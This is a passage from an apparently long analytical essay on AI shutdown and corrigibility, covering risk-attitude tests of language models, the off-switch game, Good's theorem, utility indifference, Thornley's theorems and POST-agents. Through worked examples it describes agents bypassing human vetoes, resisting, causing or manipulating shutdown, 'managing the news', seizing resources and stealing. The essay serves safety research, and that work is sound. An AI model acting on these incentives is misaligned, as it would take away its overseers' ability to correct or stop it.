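Varying the probability of a single prize doesn't distinguish the agent from a risk-neutral one either. The agent is indifferent between a chance p of winning G and a sure amount S when p²G² = S², which means pG = S. Tak and colleagues used gambles of this kind to estimate how Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba, weights probabilities. With reasoning switched on, its weights were close to the stated probabilities and its utility was close to linear. An agent with p² and squared utility would have given the same answers, though the natural explanation is that Qwen3 computes averages.

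Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the stakes, using dollar gambles with an even chance of paying 50 percent above or below the average. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the average was $10, but gave up about 8 percent of the average to avoid the risk when it was $10 million. Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent at $10 and about 15 percent at $10 million. An agent can show such a rise without violating the axiom. An expected utility maximiser with $5 million in savings and logarithmic utility would be almost neutral at $10 and give up about 9 percent at $10 million. Our agent with the risk function p² and linear utility would give up 25 percent at all stakes.

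Some other tests look relevant but don't show whether a model violates independence. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tests language models for the certainty effect. It compares choices between two risky options with choices made after the option with the lower average payout is replaced by that average for certain. Ordinary risk aversion can produce a preference for the sure version without violating independence. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asks models to bid for the St. Petersburg game, Nicholas Bernoulli's casino game. A modest bid is consistent with maximizing expected logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence.

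The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different property from the independence axiom. It concerns adding an option to the menu, while the axiom concerns mixing the same lottery into both options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others could change the strength of a model's preference between the original two, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent that always picks the option with the highest value under the risk function p² ignores bad additions to the menu, but it still violates the axiom.

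All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse, while most of those that Mikaelson and colleagues tested with tokens were close to risk-neutral. The tasks differ, but the gap may be partly because Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter answer, so the models could not work through a calculation first.

Tak and colleagues did find one pattern that could be a violation. Most of the models they tested nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of two colours to an urn with an unknown mix, as many people do. But only drawing a red ball won the prize, so a model might have assigned a lower probability to drawing red from the unknown urn. If it also preferred the known urn when the other colour won, no set of probabilities could explain both choices.

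None of these studies reports how models answer Allais's pairs, though this would be easy to test. Experimenters would need to allow for randomness, because models usually sample their answers. Echenique and Tserenjigmid showed that random error can produce an apparent Allais pattern in people's choices, and the same is true of models. But an experimenter can put each question to thousands of fresh copies of a model, or read the probability of each answer directly if the model's weights are public. The results would show whether the model usually takes the sure amount in one question and the riskier option in the other.

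### From answers to conduct

Even a good test of a model's stated choices would not show how it acts when it manages money or runs code. Mikaelson and colleagues say there is no guarantee that answers about lotteries predict behaviour in such settings, and they plan to study whether risk-tolerant models are more likely to cheat on tasks. Real decisions rarely come with stated probabilities, so an agent also has to estimate the chances and decide which outcomes to consider.

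In the researchers' realistic stories, the models' answers depended heavily on the setting. When a bad result triggered a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were cautious and rewording hardly changed their answers. When a bad result only meant less of something, such as fewer trips, some models were also cautious, but small changes in wording affected their answers much more. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model decides each time whether to maximise the number or hold back.

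Prompts can also override a model's usual attitude. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, models told to act like a mildly fearful person never gambled. A model's choice also may not follow from its reasoning. When the researchers asked Qwen3 whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should probably say it was indifferent, but then chose the $30.

Mazeika and colleagues compared fitted utilities with models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. That rate is far better than chance but much too low for the utilities to predict a choice that depends on one percentage point of risk.

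### Giving an AI its user's attitude to risk

Developers may also decide how an AI should treat risk. Mikaelson and colleagues, citing earlier work by Hayley Clatterbuck and others, argue that an agent serves its users best if it takes the risks that suit their goals, so it can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough. If a user would choose A and D after careful thought, an agent that chooses for her should do the same, and it would then violate independence by design.

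Buchanan and Foster showed that developers can give a model at least a simple attitude to risk. They trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Their method sets a single number for the trade-off between return and risk. To reproduce a user's Allais choices, developers would also need to measure how she weights probabilities and train the model to weight them the same way.

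Some models already adjust to the person or system they are choosing for. These are the certainty equivalents that Mikaelson and colleagues found for the same gamble over 20 tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

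Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were much more cautious when choosing on behalf of a person, while GPT-5.6 didn't adjust at all. The extra caution is a reasonable guess about people in general, but it may be wrong for a particular user.

An agent that copies its user's attitude will also copy her mistakes, and the methods Bernheim and colleagues compared gave conflicting results about which risky choices are mistakes. A developer could show users what a rule implies and then ask whether they endorse it, as Mongin wants experimenters to do.

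Scale creates a conflict between the company and its users. Suppose an AI can accept the bet from Armstrong's case, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, once for each of a million users. Together they will gain about $50 million, with a standard deviation of only $150,000, so the company can treat the total as practically certain. But each user gets only one bet, and about half of them will lose $100. A user with the risk function p² would refuse the bet, and an agent acting for her should refuse it too, unless the users have agreed to share their gains and losses.

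## Would an AI that violates the axiom still defer to a human?

An AI that copies its user's attitude to risk may violate independence by design, so it matters whether the user could still overrule it. The best-known argument that an AI would allow this uses a simple model, the off-switch game, which assumes that the AI maximises expected utility.

### The off-switch game

Most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design without this problem. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action and has three options:

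- Act at once, bypassing the off switch.
- Defer: propose the action, and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which has utility 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

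If the human approves exactly those actions that are good for her, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. A more confident robot gains less from deferring, but it still gains something while it has any doubt. For example, if Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

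The robot has a reason to defer only if the human's answer depends on what is good for her. If lightning decided whether the robot shut down, deferring would be worth some average of the values of acting and doing nothing, which is never more than the better of the two. The robot also has to be uncertain what the action is worth. If it is sure, it gains nothing by asking, and it will bypass a human who might choose wrongly.

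### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it is better not to bet. But suppose one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate forecast first can make a bet worth 25 cents on average.

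The proof is short. Let f be the best act available now, and let E stand for each thing the agent might learn.

1. The agent could do f whatever it learns, which is exactly as good as choosing f now.
2. Once it has learned E, it picks the best act given E. Given E, that act is at least as good as f.
3. Averaging over everything it might learn gives

Σ p(E) × max_g EU(g | E) ≥ Σ p(E) × EU(f | E) = EU(f).

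The last step treats the value of f as a weighted average of the values it would have after each possible discovery, so improving what happens after one discovery and leaving the rest unchanged must improve f. Independence guarantees this, but an agent with a risk function such as p² doesn't value acts that way.

### Why an agent might refuse free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X, but prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise. Before it chooses between the gambles, someone offers to tell it whether Z has come up. If it accepts and Z has not come up, it will take Y, so accepting the offer amounts to choosing the gamble with Y. It prefers the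 gamble with X, so it refuses the offer.

The agent from the money pump, for example, prefers the sure million to gamble B, but no longer does once it learns that the ticket number is above 89. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, point out that such an agent would rather not learn whether the number is above 89.

Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that true evidence can lead someone to a choice that turns out worse than the one they would have made without it. For an expected utility maximiser, the chance of a better decision always makes up for this risk, but for an agent that gives extra weight to bad results it may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that an agent with the attitude to risk that Buchak describes can have reason to avoid evidence even if it wants only accurate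 beliefs, so building an AI with only that aim would not solve the problem.

Agents without precise probabilities have a similar problem, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows. In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. An agent that goes by the lowest expected utility values a bet on "black or yellow" at 2/3, so it prefers the bet to a sure 0.5. Suppose it can first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the chance that it is black could be as low as zero, so the agent would take the sure 0.5. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, so the plan to learn first is worth only 0.5, and the agent prefers to bet without learning.

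Wakker's argument relies on separability, as the money pumps did. An agent that sticks to the plan it ranked best at the start can receive new information and still follow that plan. Ye generalizes this in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*: more evidence gives an agent more plans to choose from, so an agent that is certain to follow the best of them is never worse off for getting more. A resolute or updateless AI therefore has no reason of this kind to avoid information.

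Neth applies the problem to the off-switch game. If Rob defers in order to learn, an agent that violates independence might not defer, because such agents don't always want to learn. One response is not to build them. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their AI systems to be too, so ruling out such agents has a drawback.

### If the human never errs

In the original game, Neth's worry about independence doesn't arise. When Alice never makes a mistake, asking gives her the value of the hotel if that is positive and 0 if it isn't. In every state of the world, this is at least as good as booking and at least as good as doing nothing. Any agent that respects dominance will therefore find asking at least as good as either alternative. These are the values for the hotel with different attitudes to risk:

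| | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −6.7 | 26.7 |
| Ask Alice | 18 | 7.2 | 31.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome values both asking and doing nothing at 0. It might therefore switch itself off without asking, but it wouldn't book the hotel.

Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proved more generally that agents that satisfy separability never refuse *perfect* information, which removes all the uncertainty, if and only if they respect a weak form of dominance. Rob doesn't learn from Alice's answer how much she likes the hotel, but he learns everything that matters for choosing between the hotel and nothing.

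The theorem also shows where to expect trouble, since a planner that values fair chances can violate dominance and may then bypass even a human who never errs. Suppose an AI is about to give a prize to Ann if a coin landed heads and to Bob if it landed tails, and only the human can see the coin. If the human switches the AI off, Ann gets the prize and a small bonus. The AI uses the ex ante formula with square roots, which values the prize with the bonus at 0.275 and the prize alone at 0.25, whoever gets it. The human ranks results the same way, and so will switch the AI off whatever the coin shows. But the AI doesn't know how the coin landed, so going ahead gives Ann and Bob an even chance each. It values that at 0.5, more than the 0.275 from deferring, and therefore acts without asking.

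### If the human sometimes errs

Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI shouldn't always defer to them. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for the expected utility of deferring to a human who errs:

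P(good) × P(approves if good) × average value if good + P(bad) × P(approves if bad) × average value if bad.

These averages aren't enough for an agent with a risk function, because the whole spread of values matters. Suppose an act is worth +10 or −6 with equal probability, and the human vetoes every bad act but also mistakenly vetoes half of the good ones. Deferring then gives a 25 percent chance of +10 and otherwise 0.

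| Agent | Act | Defer | Switch itself off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | Defers |
| r(p) = √p | 5.31 | 5 | 0 | Acts |
| r(p) = p² | −2 | 0.625 | 0 | Defers |

All three agents have the same beliefs and utilities, but the one that gives extra weight to good results bypasses the human. This agent weights probabilities by √p, but raising p to any power below about 0.74 leads to the same choice.

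The cautious agent defers, and the reason applies beyond this example. A veto replaces the result of the act with 0, which is a gain if the result was bad and a loss if it was good. Preventing bad results raises the probabilities of reaching utility levels up to 0. Those probabilities are already high, and p² is steepest at high probabilities. Preventing good results lowers the probabilities of reaching levels above 0. These probabilities are smaller, and p² is flatter there. The agent with p² therefore gives the gains more weight relative to the losses than an expected utility maximiser does. If the expected utility maximiser would rather defer than act, so would the cautious agent, whatever mistakes the human makes.

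The cautious agent may still prefer to switch itself off. Suppose the human approves every good act and half of the bad ones. Deferring then has an expected utility of 3.5, but the agent with risk function p² values it at −0.125, so it shuts down. Shutting down makes the agent less useful, but it doesn't take control away from anyone.

This result depends on shutdown having a known value, here 0. If stopping the AI leaves a gamble in place, Wakker's problem arises again. Suppose Alice's savings are in Allais's gamble B, and her assistant can swap them for a sure million. Both have the risk function p² and the same utilities. If the assistant waits, Alice will first hear whether the ticket number is above 89. If it is, she will veto the swap, and if it isn't, the swap makes no difference. Waiting therefore means keeping B, which the assistant values at 0.9901, while swapping now is worth 1.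 So the assistant swaps before she can object, even though she will soon know more than it does.

Whether this is disobedience is debatable. If the assistant asked Alice now, before she heard anything, she would tell it to swap, so it is following her present preference over her later one. If Alice and the assistant were both expected utility maximisers with the same utilities and initial beliefs, Good's theorem would rule out this conflict.

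Deference can also be a problem when the assistant satisfies independence but the user doesn't. Wängberg and colleagues list inconsistent preferences among the reasons people make wrong decisions, citing Allais. An assistant that took this view would treat a user's caution as a mistake even if she had thought it through, and would have less reason to defer to her.

### What goes wrong even with expected utility

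Neth also describes a failure that does not depend on violating independence. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, but there is a small chance that her answer is the opposite of what she wants. She may be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob may mishear her. Without errors, asking is better than booking by only 0.5, so Rob books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2 percent. The limit is about 2 percent with the risk function p² and about 0.9 percent with √p.

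Good's theorem still holds here because it is about learning, and an AI that defers must also do what Alice tells it. If it only listened, it could ignore her. Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's opinion, but this gives her no control, because he will book the hotel whatever she answers. Listening and then deciding is therefore worth exactly 40, while deferring is worth slightly less than 40 with an error rate of 2 percent.

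Neth accepts that an AI with good reason to distrust an answer ought to overrule it, if the AI's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe when designers can't write down the right goals, and the right initial beliefs about people's preferences are probably just as hard to write down. With any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident AI will bypass the human. If its plan is irreversible, one such case could be catastrophic.

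Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. In Neth's other paper, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If she sees the first toss and reasons well, she can make a modest bet worth 1/3 on average. But she may become overconfident and make a reckless bet worth −2. If she thinks the chance of this is above 1/7, she is better off not looking, even though she maximises expected utility. An AI could have similar doubts, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Those doubts matter if the AI hears Alice's view and then decides for itself, but if her veto takes effect automatically, the AI doesn't have to interpret it correctly.

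Private information can prevent deference even when the human is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the AI wants. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of an operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

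| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best response is to approve only if she has version 2.0, which gives an expected value of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she knows the code is modern, so she approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Replacing expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility, using the risk function p², doesn't change the best policy. That policy is now worth 0.44, while always asking is worth at most 0.

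If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, it can always defer without loss. Otherwise, letting the human observe more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues find that better communication can also reduce deference if the channel is still limited.

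Asking may also carry a penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) applies one for each question and another if the human steps in to correct the AI. When Rob is fairly confident about the hotel, a penalty of more than 0.5 is enough to stop it asking, even if Alice never errs. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants. This doesn't rely on Good's theorem, but deference then depends on getting the rewards right.

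### When the human can't rank the options

An AI may also stop deferring because it mistakes indecision for error. People sometimes can't compare two options. If they have to choose anyway, they may pick at random and choose differently the next time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that such a person will look less than fully rational to an AI that assumes she can rank every pair of options. The more random her answers seem, the less reason the AI has to ask her, and if they seem completely random, her veto is of no use to it.

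Benavoli and colleagues would drop the completeness axiom, so that an AI can represent a human who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Developers make this harder when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, because the people usually have to pick one. The AI must also stay uncertain about the preferences the human does have. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), by the same group, shows that when the human's rationality is limited, an AI that settles on a single estimate of her utility has no incentive to leave its off switch alone.

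## Which results about shutdown survive without the axiom?

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it doesn't know what the human wants. An AI that is confident about its goals lacks this reason to defer, even though its designers may have given it the wrong goals. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether such an AI could still be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge without resisting or manipulating them.

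They studied a small version of the question, the shutdown problem. An expected utility maximiser has a shutdown button, and its designers want a utility function with five properties:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
- Any machines or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
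- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the ordinary work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. By doing slightly worse work, worth 9, the agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90. It will lower the chance if the reward for shutting down is below 7.75 and raise it if the reward is above 10.25. Between those values it leaves the button alone, but this range narrows if tampering reduces the value of the work by less. The value of the ordinary work also changes as the agent has good or bad luck, so a reward that starts within the range may later fall outside it.

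The agent with the risk function p² has much the same problem, with limits of 8.55 and 10.34. Any agent that respects stochastic dominance prefers to shift probability from a worse result to a better one. Violating independence can change how much the agent will give up to make that shift, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference is to keep adjusting the reward so that the agent never gains or loses by a press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility after a press is its shutdown utility S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

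f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

where N is the utility of its ordinary work. The correction makes the expected utility of a press equal to the expected utility of no press. An action is therefore worth E[N | no press, a], and the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. If somebody does, it shuts down.

This meets the first condition but fails others. If the agent writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. For the same reason, it would rewrite itself without the shutdown behaviour if that made its ordinary work even a little easier.

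The agent also tries to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it utility 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, heads is the only case without a press, so it expects 10. *Corrigibility* suggests that causal reasoning might fix this problem, but considers the problem about successors harder. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on LessWrong, adds that, however likely a press is, the agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

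This agent formally maximises expected utility, but the correction gives the same shutdown a different utility depending on which action led to it. This is close to labelling each outcome with the lottery it came from. If we describe outcomes only by what happens, the agent violates independence. Its rule is a limiting case of Chew's weighted utility, with a weight of zero on every outcome that includes a press.

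For example, let X be a 50% chance of a press and a 50% chance of no press with utility 10, and let Y be no press with utility 9 for certain. The agent values X at 10 and Y at 9. Now suppose X and Y are each mixed, in equal parts, with no press and utility 0. The agent values the mixture with X at 3.33 and the mixture with Y at 4.5, so its preference reverses. The arm works in the same way, by removing bad results from the average.

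### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that don't assume the agent maximises expected utility. The first is that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause a press. The second is that an agent with many preferences will rarely lack one about shutdown. The third is that a patient agent will sometimes give up something now to prevent or cause a press later.

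| Condition | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | As in expected utility theory | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | As in expected utility theory | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Tampering doesn't matter to the agent in itself | 1 |
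| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, otherwise Y, to a smaller one | 1 |
| Pareto Indifference | Two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |
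| Patience | The agent will give up some utility now for enough utility later | 3 |

The theorems don't assume the independence axiom. Option Set Independence has a similar name, but it concerns menus. The two conditions about shifting probability are weakened forms of the axiom, and only the First Theorem uses them. Its proof needs the first condition only for final outcomes, where the agent with the risk function p² also satisfies it.

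Better Chances is more demanding. It follows from stochastic dominance if running and shutting down each lead to a known result. But suppose running gives an even chance of utility 0 or 1, which our agent values at 0.25, and shutting down gives 0.24 for certain. The agent prefers to keep running. There is a 50 percent chance that people will press the button, and the agent can lower it to 25 percent or raise it to 100 percent.

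| | Chance of a press | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 25% | 0.201 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 0.183 |
| Cause | 100% | 0.240 |

The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown, although it would rather keep running. The First Theorem doesn't apply to it, but it is no safer. Leaving the button alone is always a mixture of the other two options, and an agent with this risk function never prefers a mixture to both of its parts. An agent that likes mixtures could prefer to leave the button alone, but only when people's chance of pressing it was close to the chance the agent likes best. Otherwise it would have a reason to influence people to move their chance of pressing towards that one.

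The Second Theorem doesn't depend on mixing lotteries. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a life that is either short or long. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it must prefer one life to the other in at least 30 of the 36 short-long pairs.

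The Third Theorem doesn't depend on probabilities either. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down tomorrow morning and running through tomorrow without discovering anything. By transitivity, it will give up 50 facts today to avoid shutting down before it can find the 101. If resisting shutdown worked only some of the time, the number of facts it would give up would depend on how it weighs probabilities, but its motive would be the same.

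### Four actions that form a cycle

*An Impossibility Proof* combines two conditions that seem reasonable for an agent that should not care whether some event happens. The first, "sane pure bets", requires the agent to pick the action with higher expected utility when two actions make the event equally likely. The second, "weak indifference", requires the agent to pick an action that is better whether or not the event happens, even if the other action makes the event more or less likely, so the agent won't give up utility just to change the event's probability.

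In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent sends a courier to one of them with a bet on the winner. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a small fee to carry a bet on the other country.

| Action | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
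| Go north, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Go north, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Go south, bet on Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Go south, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first condition implies that the second action is better than the first, since the chances are the same and the bet is better. The second condition implies that the third action is better than the second, because it pays 0.1 more whoever wins. The same two arguments show that the fourth is better than the third and the first is better than the fourth, which completes a cycle.

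The proof mentions expected utility but uses very little of the theory, and it doesn't assume independence. If we add 0.1 to every payoff and divide by 1.1, we can read the results as chances of winning a single prize. The first and third steps then follow for any agent that prefers a better chance of the prize, including one with the risk function p². Giving up independence therefore doesn't make the two conditions compatible. An agent must still violate one of them or have cyclic preferences. Utility indifference violates the sane pure bets condition, as the offer to risk a million paperclips shows.

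### Why resources and survival are useful

The shutdown problem is one case of a broader claim, which goes back to Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that most goals give an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and keep its goals. An agent that acquires resources gains options and loses none, so its best option is at least as good as before. This reasoning requires the agent to rank its options, but not to weigh probabilities in any particular way.

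To show that "most" goals favour staying on, we also have to count them. Suppose an agent that keeps running can bring about any one of three outcomes, and shutdown leads to a fourth. Three quarters of the possible strict rankings of the four put one of the first three at the top. The same count works for agents with the risk function p², because swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives another agent with that risk function. The way we describe outcomes matters more than the risk function. If a goal may concern every detail of what the agent does and observes, the count no longer favours staying on.

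Independence matters when an agent can't rely on its own later choices. An extra option was a disadvantage for the sophisticated chooser who paid a dealer to withdraw an offer. A resolute agent can rely on its later choices, so it still has the usual reason to want more options.

An agent's attitude to risk also affects which bids for power it finds worthwhile. Suppose an AI has a utility of 1 now and could try to seize resources that would raise it to 2, with a 60 percent chance of success and a utility of 0 if it fails. An expected utility maximiser values the attempt at 1.2 and goes ahead. An agent that weights a probability p as p² values it at 0.72 and doesn't try. An agent that uses √p would try even with a 30 percent chance of success, since it would value that attempt at about 1.10. So violating independence doesn't ensure restraint. It isn't necessary for restraint either, because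 an expected utility maximiser whose utility levels off quickly as it gains resources would also be cautious.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Some violations of independence are more useful. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time before shutdown. A POST-agent that makes paperclips prefers the trajectory with more paperclips when two trajectories are equally long. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many paperclips either contains, and chooses between them at random. Developers train such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thornley and coauthors have tested this method successfully on simple agents.

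These agents escape the Second and Third Theorems by giving up completeness. They don't resist shutdown at random, because in realistic choices every option has some chance of every length. The agent can therefore compare two options length by length. Thornley gives this example:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
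| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a POST-agent allows it, because it then gets one more paperclip than if it resisted, whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley uses the name Neutrality for this property, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to change the probability of an early or late shutdown.

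With some further conditions, this becomes Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises

V(X) = u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ),

where Xᵢ is what option X offers if the trajectory has length i, and uᵢ gives its expected utility. The agent maximises expected utility within each length, but the probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Designers can make some lengths count more by rescaling the utilities. In the war example, if the two possible winners take the place of the two lengths, the four actions score 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.8. There is no cycle, because the agent gives up sane pure bets.

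Neutrality+ violates independence. Suppose X and Y each have an even chance of a short or a long trajectory, and Z is always long and worth 0. We compare X with Y, and then a half-and-half mixture of X and Z with the same mixture of Y and Z:

| | Utility if short | Utility if long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X or Z | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y or Z | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The agent prefers Y to X but prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. Mixing in Z doesn't change what happens on short trajectories, but two thirds of the probability of a long trajectory now comes from Z, so Y's advantage on long trajectories shrinks.

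This also shows a slip in Thornley's derivation. One of its conditions is that if X and Y are equally good and have the same chances of each length, mixing both with any Z leaves them equally good. If Y's advantage on long trajectories were 1 instead of 2, X and Y would tie, and mixing in Z would break the tie. But the proof uses the condition only when Z has none of the lengths that X and Y have, and Neutrality+ is compatible with this weaker condition, so the result still holds.

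Thornley shows that Neutrality alone conflicts with independence. Suppose X and Y are both worth 1 if the trajectory is short. If it is long, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 5, but the chance of a long trajectory is 20 percent under X and 80 percent under Y. A neutral agent prefers X. If each is mixed half and half with a trajectory that is certainly long and worth 1, the average value of a long trajectory becomes 1.83 with X and 2.78 with Y, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y. An agent of this kind that won't give up value for a longer life must therefore violate the axiom, which is the best argument that a violation can help.

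It also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown almost certain, which would cost the user a further $100. The agent steals because it gets a dollar more that way whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

The agent may also manage the news. Suppose it has already earned $2 and a coin is about to be tossed. On heads, it runs on and earns nothing more. On tails, it will probably shut down early, but it will earn another $3 if it runs on. Building a robot that resists shutdown on tails would make a long trajectory more likely to be a profitable one, raising the average value of a long trajectory from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot before the toss. Once the coin has landed tails,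 it won't pay anything to resist, because doing so would leave it with less money at each trajectory length.

### Would a POST-agent rewrite itself?

The agent with the robot has the same conflict between earlier and later choices as the agents in the money pumps, and it might change its preferences to remove the conflict. Thornley acknowledges this danger but replies that changing preferences is difficult and takes resources, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that takes the fewest, which people could probably notice easily. If the agent did succeed, it could hardly do better than to shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best, which is fairly harmless.

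Incomplete preferences are also open to money pumps, which Thornley suggests the agent can avoid through resolute choice. But an agent that ranked all its plans in advance could plan to resist shutdown on tails and then do so, without needing a robot. The safeguard against managing the news works only if the agent considers what is still possible after the toss. Developers would therefore need an agent that is resolute about some things and not others, which is harder to train than general resoluteness.

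Successors may be less of a problem. Exact copies of the agent will also be neutral, and building a capable successor that isn't neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for. A POST-agent can still block a shutdown button by accident, for example by putting a factory on top of it, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

### Two subagents and one button

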